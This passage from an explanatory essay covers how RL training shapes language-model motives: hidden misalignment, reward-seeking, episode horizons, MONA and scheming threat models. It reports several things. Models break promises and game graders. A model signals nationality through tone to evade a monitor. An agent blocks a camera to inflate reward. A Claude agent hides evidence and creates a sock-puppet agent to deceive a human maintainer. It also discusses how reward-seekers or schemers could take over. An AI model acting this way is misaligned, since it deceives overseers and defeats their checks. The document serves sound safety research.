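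Mixing the two kinds of data left a much larger hidden effect. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the coding prompt and 25% of the time with it. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to someone bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

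Anthropic's RL experiments had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues report that safety training on chat conversations removed misconduct from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

This resembles the mice that stopped favouring a movement but quickly resumed it when the laser came back on. However, the models may have learned to respond to context from the start. Even without corrective data, coding cues raised the rate of misaligned answers in GPT-4o from 20% to 65%. The benign examples may then have removed the general tendency to give misaligned answers but left the tendency to give them in response to coding cues. Measuring the response to the same cues before and after corrective training would show whether that training creates the dependence on context or only makes an existing one visible.

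Inoculation can also leave a hidden tendency to misbehave. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The models behaved well by default, but they gave misaligned answers when prompted with "You are evil" and, to some extent, with prompts about writing code, whether insecure or secure.

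The effect is smaller when the training is closer to RL. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to follow an instruction to give false answers to trivia questions. When they repeated that instruction in the test, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own responses and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. They have not tested full RL. A fair equivalent of the mouse experiment would give the model many chances to misbehave during RL without rewarding it for doing so, then test it in situations not covered by the training.

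### Behaviour that never occurs

A mouse cannot earn a reward for a movement it never makes, and a policy-gradient method cannot credit a response that the model never produces. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by changing how often models produced a film quotation before RL. They fine-tuned some copies of each model to produce the quotation and others to avoid it. RL then rewarded a response only if it contained the exact words:

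| Model | Share with the quotation before RL | Share after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to produce it | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B, unchanged | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unchanged | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unchanged | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 0.00% | 0.00% |

All the copies trained to avoid the quotation also stayed at zero. A small difference in the starting rate can matter greatly. If a model makes attempts in groups of eight, a starting rate of 3.52% gives a 25% chance that at least one attempt in a group contains the quotation. At 0.48%, the chance is under 4%, so the model has nothing to learn from in most groups. Qwen2-7B itself made little progress for about 40 steps before it began to improve.

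Rewarding partial success can overcome this limit. When Clay and colleagues gave more reward to responses that came closer to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B came to produce it almost half the time. They also trained another model on a single competition problem, which it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the right answer raised the success rate to 10.2%. With partial credit for five intermediate results, the rate reached 92.2%, and the model combined steps into solutions that differed from the reference solution. The tests used the same problem as the training, so they do not establish that the model improved at mathematics in general.

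Partial credit works because the model already produces the intermediate steps. A copy of the model trained to avoid the correct answer also learned to earn partial credit, but it never solved the problem. The prediction therefore applies to the parts of a behaviour that can earn reward, and RL can combine familiar parts into a behaviour the model had almost never produced.

*Checking the Checkers* describes a similar dependence in reward hacking. Unlike Qwen models of about the same size, Llama-3.1-8B resisted learning to hack even after researchers primed it to do so. Whether a flaw in the scoring leads to hacking therefore depends partly on what the model tends to try.

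Any method that learns only from its own attempts has this limit, whether or not it resembles a brain. The comparison with brains would add something if rewarding one behaviour also made a similar, untried one more likely. To test this, researchers could reward a slightly different quotation and calculate the original's probability directly from the model, which is possible even when the original is too unlikely to appear in samples. If that probability rose before the original had ever appeared, the effect of the reward would have spread from one quotation to the other through their similarity.

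### Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer

In earlier experiments, random rewards raised the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even though such rewards should favour no feature on average. Clay and colleagues found that the effect depends on the prompts as well as the model. Random rewards again improved the model's scores with 100 mathematics prompts, but with 10,000 prompts from general conversations they brought little improvement on one mathematics test and lowered the score on another.

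Random rewards only harmed OLMo 3, which lacks Qwen's strong bias towards mathematics. After about 400 steps on 100 mathematics prompts, its accuracy on school mathematics problems dropped from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points. When it was trained on 10,000 varied prompts instead, all three abilities collapsed.

Clay and colleagues argue that training on a few prompts makes a model more certain of what it already tends to write, partly because likely responses receive random rewards more often. But likely responses also receive low random scores more often, so chance drift and the ways GRPO differs from the plain policy gradient are more plausible causes.

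*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds detail to the explanation that Qwen had memorised the test problems during pretraining. The model already gave the correct answers a high probability, but not in the required format. Accuracy rose sharply once training with random rewards had made that format more common. Random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on newly generated ten-step calculations, which the model could not have memorised.

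Testing the model on new problems that it can already often solve would help distinguish memory from a general sharpening of existing skills. If random rewards improve accuracy on those problems, memory cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison between narrow and broad prompts needs another control, because Clay's narrow set was also a hundred times smaller. Training on 10,000 mathematics prompts and on 100 varied ones would separate the effect of subject from the effect of repetition.

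## Reward-seeking and the time horizon of trained goals

A model that scores well in training may be trying to do the task, or it may be choosing whatever it expects the grader to score highly. In one OpenAI training run, the model's behaviour came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. How far ahead such a model's goals extend is a separate question. RL fine-tuning favours planning up to the end of an episode. It does not directly reinforce goals beyond that point, but a longer-term goal can survive training if it leads to high scores.

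### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The 2026 essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to ask when training would make reward-seeking common. It supposes that in each attempt a language model either reasons about how to get reward or does not. Let p be the share of attempts with such reasoning, S the average score of those attempts, and L the average score of the rest. Then

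average score = pS + (1 − p)L

The essay calls p the propensity for reward-seeking, S the reward-seeking skill and L the local skill, because habits that ignore reward may work only in one kind of task. The difference S − L is the skill gap. If each of the three quantities has its own logit, following the gradient gives

change in logit of p = p(1 − p)(S − L)

change in logit of S = a p S(1 − S)

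change in logit of L = b (1 − p) L(1 − L)

The first line is the average push that training gives to any feature of a response. The constants a and b, called learnabilities, set how fast each skill improves with practice. The last two lines contain p and 1 − p because each skill is practiced only in the attempts that use it.

When reward-seeking starts out rare in a single environment (one kind of training task), the local skill can easily catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. Suppose 1% of attempts involve reward-seeking, with a skill of 0.9, while the local skill starts at 0.5. The local skill gets almost all the practice. If b is 1 and the reward-seeking skill stays at 0.9, the local skill catches up when reward-seeking has risen to only 1.02% of attempts. After that, reward-seeking has no advantage.

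With more environments, learning in one can transfer to the others. If a habit transfers between any two environments at a rate c, then with N environments it grows 1 + (N − 1)c times as fast. Suppose c is 0.1 for the habit of thinking about reward and zero for the local skills:

| Number of environments | Share of reward-seeking attempts when local skills catch up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02% |
| 100 | 1.2% |
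| 500 | 8% |
| 600 | 97% |

The jump is sudden because the more often the model thinks about reward, the more often training can reinforce it. Here p passes 50% after about 575 environments if it starts at 1%, and after about 5,700 if it starts at 0.1%. The essay reports the same kind of relation in its simulations, where plotting the number of environments needed against the starting share on logarithmic scales gives a nearly straight line.

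This result assumes that every attempt is clearly reward-seeking or clearly not, and that one number captures the tendency to seek reward in each environment. It also assumes that both skills can become perfect, that improving one does not affect the other, that transfer from different environments adds up, and that the model trains on all the environments at once. Varied training favours reward-seeking only if thinking about reward also raises scores on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The essay describes several of these assumptions as unrealistic.

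One reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks, though it has nothing to do with reward. Working out what a user wants could transfer well too, so varied training may favour many general habits, including good ones. Another reader objected that the toy model ignores the effort of learning a skill. The essay proposes testing the idea on small language models whose skill gaps researchers can set. They would first fine-tune a model to think about reward fairly often, then check whether a lower starting share of such thinking is enough when RL covers more environments.

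### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The paper's test resembles devaluation experiments in rats, where researchers change what an outcome is worth and see whether the animal still works for it.

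Telling a model what the grader prefers is unreliable, because the model may recognise a test. GPT-5.5 once did so and wrote its code in the style users preferred. The researchers instead changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy learned the reverse. If the model were reward-seeking, the copy taught that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and users prefer loops would write comprehensions, and the other copy would write loops. Because the two preferences conflict, a model that follows the grader cannot be doing so because it assumes that users want the same thing. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed an AI system complying.

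They first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved versions) from an RL run that built up the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's preferences had more influence on average at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whether they conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Results changed comparatively little when those others conflicted with each other. The increase in the grader's influence was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

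Another experiment set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete its assignment. In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The last column compares the two rates as log-odds, the measure the researchers used for coding style:

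| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards completion, so that belief did not make it less honest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar pattern. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it expects honesty to score well, and behave differently where it expects something else to.

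Learning to hack tests also made models more sensitive to the grader. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style on short Python problems was 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so the models apparently learned something broader than those specific hacks.

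The main weakness of the o3 evidence is that it comes from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to refine their documents repeatedly before the method worked, so a null result on a new model could mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. A more capable model might also detect the attempt to change its beliefs. The o3 results fit the toy model's prediction that RL can make reward-seeking more common, but they do not test its prediction about variety, because the researchers did not compare runs with different numbers of environments.

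Højmark and colleagues also cite some evidence from inside a model. Anthropic found that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during the training of Claude Fable 5. Steering the model's activity against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Similar steering had not shown that models' general estimates of success act as motives, so this result is better evidence that a reward-related representation can guide a model's behaviour.

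### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of models on human ratings, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his warning that such training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping, and that models are learning to game the grading. His example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid evidence and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the first agent's request.

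The incident is alarming whatever the motive, but it is weak evidence of reward-seeking, because an agent determined to finish the challenge would have had the same reason to deceive the maintainer as one that wanted a high score. To tell the two motives apart, researchers would need a test where finishing the challenge and scoring well require different actions, just as the experiment with promises separated honesty from the grader's approval.

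Christiano also said that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to want (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Better grading would remove some opportunities for this, but he said in an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that he expected better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help only for the next few generations of models.

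### Where credit stops

When an animal learns from a reward, an action gets less credit the longer the reward is delayed, although some dopamine neurons have much longer horizons than others. In GRPO, delay normally doesn't change how much credit an action gets within an episode, but the action gets no credit for anything that happens after the episode ends.

Suppose an agent spends the first hour of a two-hour attempt writing tests, and the tests help it catch a fatal bug in the last minute. GRPO gives writing the tests as much credit as fixing the bug. If attempts that begin this way succeed more often, training will strengthen the habit of preparing, even though the benefit comes an hour later. An animal would find this very hard to learn without a helpful cue or a reactivated memory.

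Now suppose the agent can instead use part of the attempt to write notes for future tasks. The notes lower its chance of success today from 60% to 50%, but would raise it tomorrow from 60% to 90%. If 10% of attempts include such notes, the average push on the habit is

0.1 × 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.009

Tomorrow's gain doesn't count, because today's actions never get credit for tomorrow's score. If every attempt tomorrow starts with the notes, the average score rises along with the individual scores, and GRPO subtracts that average as the baseline. So training makes the notes rarer, no matter how useful they would have been.

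*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode in this sense as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. An episode therefore need not match a single conversation. If a model does some work and then earns a separate reward for finding mistakes in it, those are two episodes, even in the same transcript. Many transcripts can also belong to one episode if developers score a project as a whole.

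Where an episode ends matters for safety because a model that cares only about its score on the present episode has little use for power it could gain only afterward. Seizing control of anything important would be hard within a short coding task but easier over a long project. Redwood Research considers takeover a much more plausible strategy for a reward-seeker that treats its entire deployment as one episode. Developers are already training agents on longer tasks, which makes episodes longer.

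### How a longer-term goal can survive

Training does not remove a goal just because it extends beyond the episode. A schemer, a model that scores well in training to serve a long-term goal, can earn the same reward as a model whose only goal is to do the task.

A toy model from the research group Geodesic, *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, shows what can happen next. It treats a language model's motives as competing patterns, each with its own logit. One pattern fails at the task, and two others, A and B, do it equally well in training but would act differently elsewhere. The log of the ratio between the shares of A and B then changes at the rate

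(share of A − share of B) × advantage

where the advantage is how far both patterns score above the current average. If A starts at 30% and B at 10%, and the advantage is 0.5, the rate is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 in A's favour. The more common pattern pulls further ahead, because training samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. This differs from the comparison with Bayesian inference, in which two motives that earn equal reward keep the same odds.

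Suppose A is the intention to help and B is a long-term goal that happens to recommend helping for now. Whichever starts out more common becomes dominant during training, and the scores along the way are the same in either case. In small batches, chance can also decide which pattern gets ahead first. Geodesic does not present this as proof that language models behave the same way. In a real network the patterns would share weights, and the equations cover only one task. Still, this is a simple reason to study a model's motives before RL begins and not just its scores afterwards.

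Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. In a discussion of the essay *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant argued that we should expect a model to seek power secretly only if doing so brings benefits within the period that training rewards, which is currently short. The participant accepted that a system meant to have only short-term desires might acquire long-term ones by accident, but thought this showed only that scheming was possible, not inevitable.

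A synaptic trace in the striatum lasts only seconds, yet people save for retirement and worry about their grandchildren. A language model has learned from text written by people with such long-term goals. So although a short training episode limits what reward can select directly, it doesn't show that the model's goals will be equally short-term.

A model's goals might also become longer-term after training. Redwood Research suggests that if a model has both a strong desire for immediate reward and a weak long-term goal, the long-term goal may come to dominate as the model reflects, because only that goal gives the model much reason to shape what it will want in the future.

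### Limiting credit to a single step

If planning across an episode can produce harmful strategies, developers could stop passing credit back from later steps to earlier ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to do this while still teaching a model to act with the future in mind. (The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".) Ordinary RL trains the action at step i on

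rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step. MONA trains it on

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happened next. A step might be one turn of a conversation. Suppose the first step earns a reward of 0.5 and lets the model earn another 1.0 dishonestly at the second. With no discounting, ordinary RL credits the first step with 1.5. MONA credits it with 0.5 plus the overseer's approval, so the model has no incentive to set up the dishonest step unless the setup looks good to the overseer.

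MONA's approval does the job of a critic, but it has to come from what the overseer can foresee. PPO's critic learns from outcomes, so if a trick keeps producing high scores, the critic will come to assign high value to the steps that lead to it.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments:

| Environment | The multi-step trick | After ordinary RL | After MONA |
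|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Write correct but very easy tests | High measured reward, poor programs | Lower measured reward, better programs |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide on it from the summary | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary | Decisions depended on nationality | Decisions did not |
| Push one block into a hole on a grid, watched by a camera | Block the camera, then push in two blocks | Learned the trick | Pushed in one block |

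The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps. In the loan task, the researchers made the correct decision match the applicant's nationality every time but the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so the model could earn more reward by passing information about nationality to the second step. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL almost never triggered the monitor, but it described the same finances in a more doubtful tone if the applicant was English than if the applicant was Welsh, then rejected the English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its accuracy fell sharply. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

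The monitor had little to do with this. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model trained with ordinary RL still hid it. They suspect that the model was already unlikely to mention nationality openly before RL began, so it mostly tried hidden ways of conveying it.

The grid task shows the effect of the horizon most clearly. Each block pushed into the hole earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and the episode ends when the camera detects a block going in. If the honest solution takes 5 steps and the trick takes 20, the honest solution earns 0.95 and the trick earns 1.80. Moving a block in front of the camera earns nothing at the time, so training reinforces that move only if the horizon is long enough to include the later reward. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, the agent switched from the honest solution to the trick. When they made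 the approval noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the trick.

MONA fails if the approval depends on outcomes. When the researchers scored each loan summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it, the model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because doing so improved the copy's decisions. MONA also doesn't stop a trick that fits into one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises the expected test inputs and returns the right outputs. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge.

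MONA also discourages good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because nobody would have approved of it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

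MONA removes the reward for setting up later tricks, but it cannot guarantee that a model won't get long-term goals from elsewhere. Redwood Research thinks that, at best, it favours a model that cares about the credit for each action separately over one that cares about the score for the whole episode. Such a model would find it nearly impossible to take over with one action, though it might still coordinate its successive actions.

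### Whether reward-seekers are safer than schemers

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a reward-seeker would be much less dangerous than a schemer. Developers can give a reward-seeker a high score using almost no resources, whereas a schemer's goal may require control of the world's resources. Copies of a reward-seeker also have different goals, because each seeks a high score for itself. If developers use one copy to monitor another and reward it for reporting misconduct, it has a reason to do so, while schemers with a shared goal would have a reason to protect each other.

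A reward-seeker is also easier to notice. It can get what it wants only in the present episode, so it cannot wait for a better opportunity and may cheat openly if an attempt is going badly. Confirming the motive is harder, because a test that honestly offers reward works only if the model believes the offer. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to almost any such test by reasoning at length about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, and this reasoning would have supported nearly any interpretation.

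A reward-seeker is safer than a schemer but still not safe. It will do good work only where someone might check, which is a serious problem if developers rely on AI systems for safety research. Faults in safety research are often hard to see, while progress in making AI more capable is easier to measure, so careless work could slow safety research more than it slows capabilities research. Redwood Research calls work that only looks good "Potemkin work", after the villages with impressive fronts and nothing behind them.

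A reward-seeker's easily satisfied goal can also be a drawback, because anyone able to offer a convincing reward, including another AI system, could persuade it to work against its developers. Its motives may also change during deployment, perhaps after one copy adopts an ambitious goal and passes it to others through shared memory. And if a reward-seeker became capable enough, taking control could be the most reliable way to secure its score, even though its developers were willing to give it that score.
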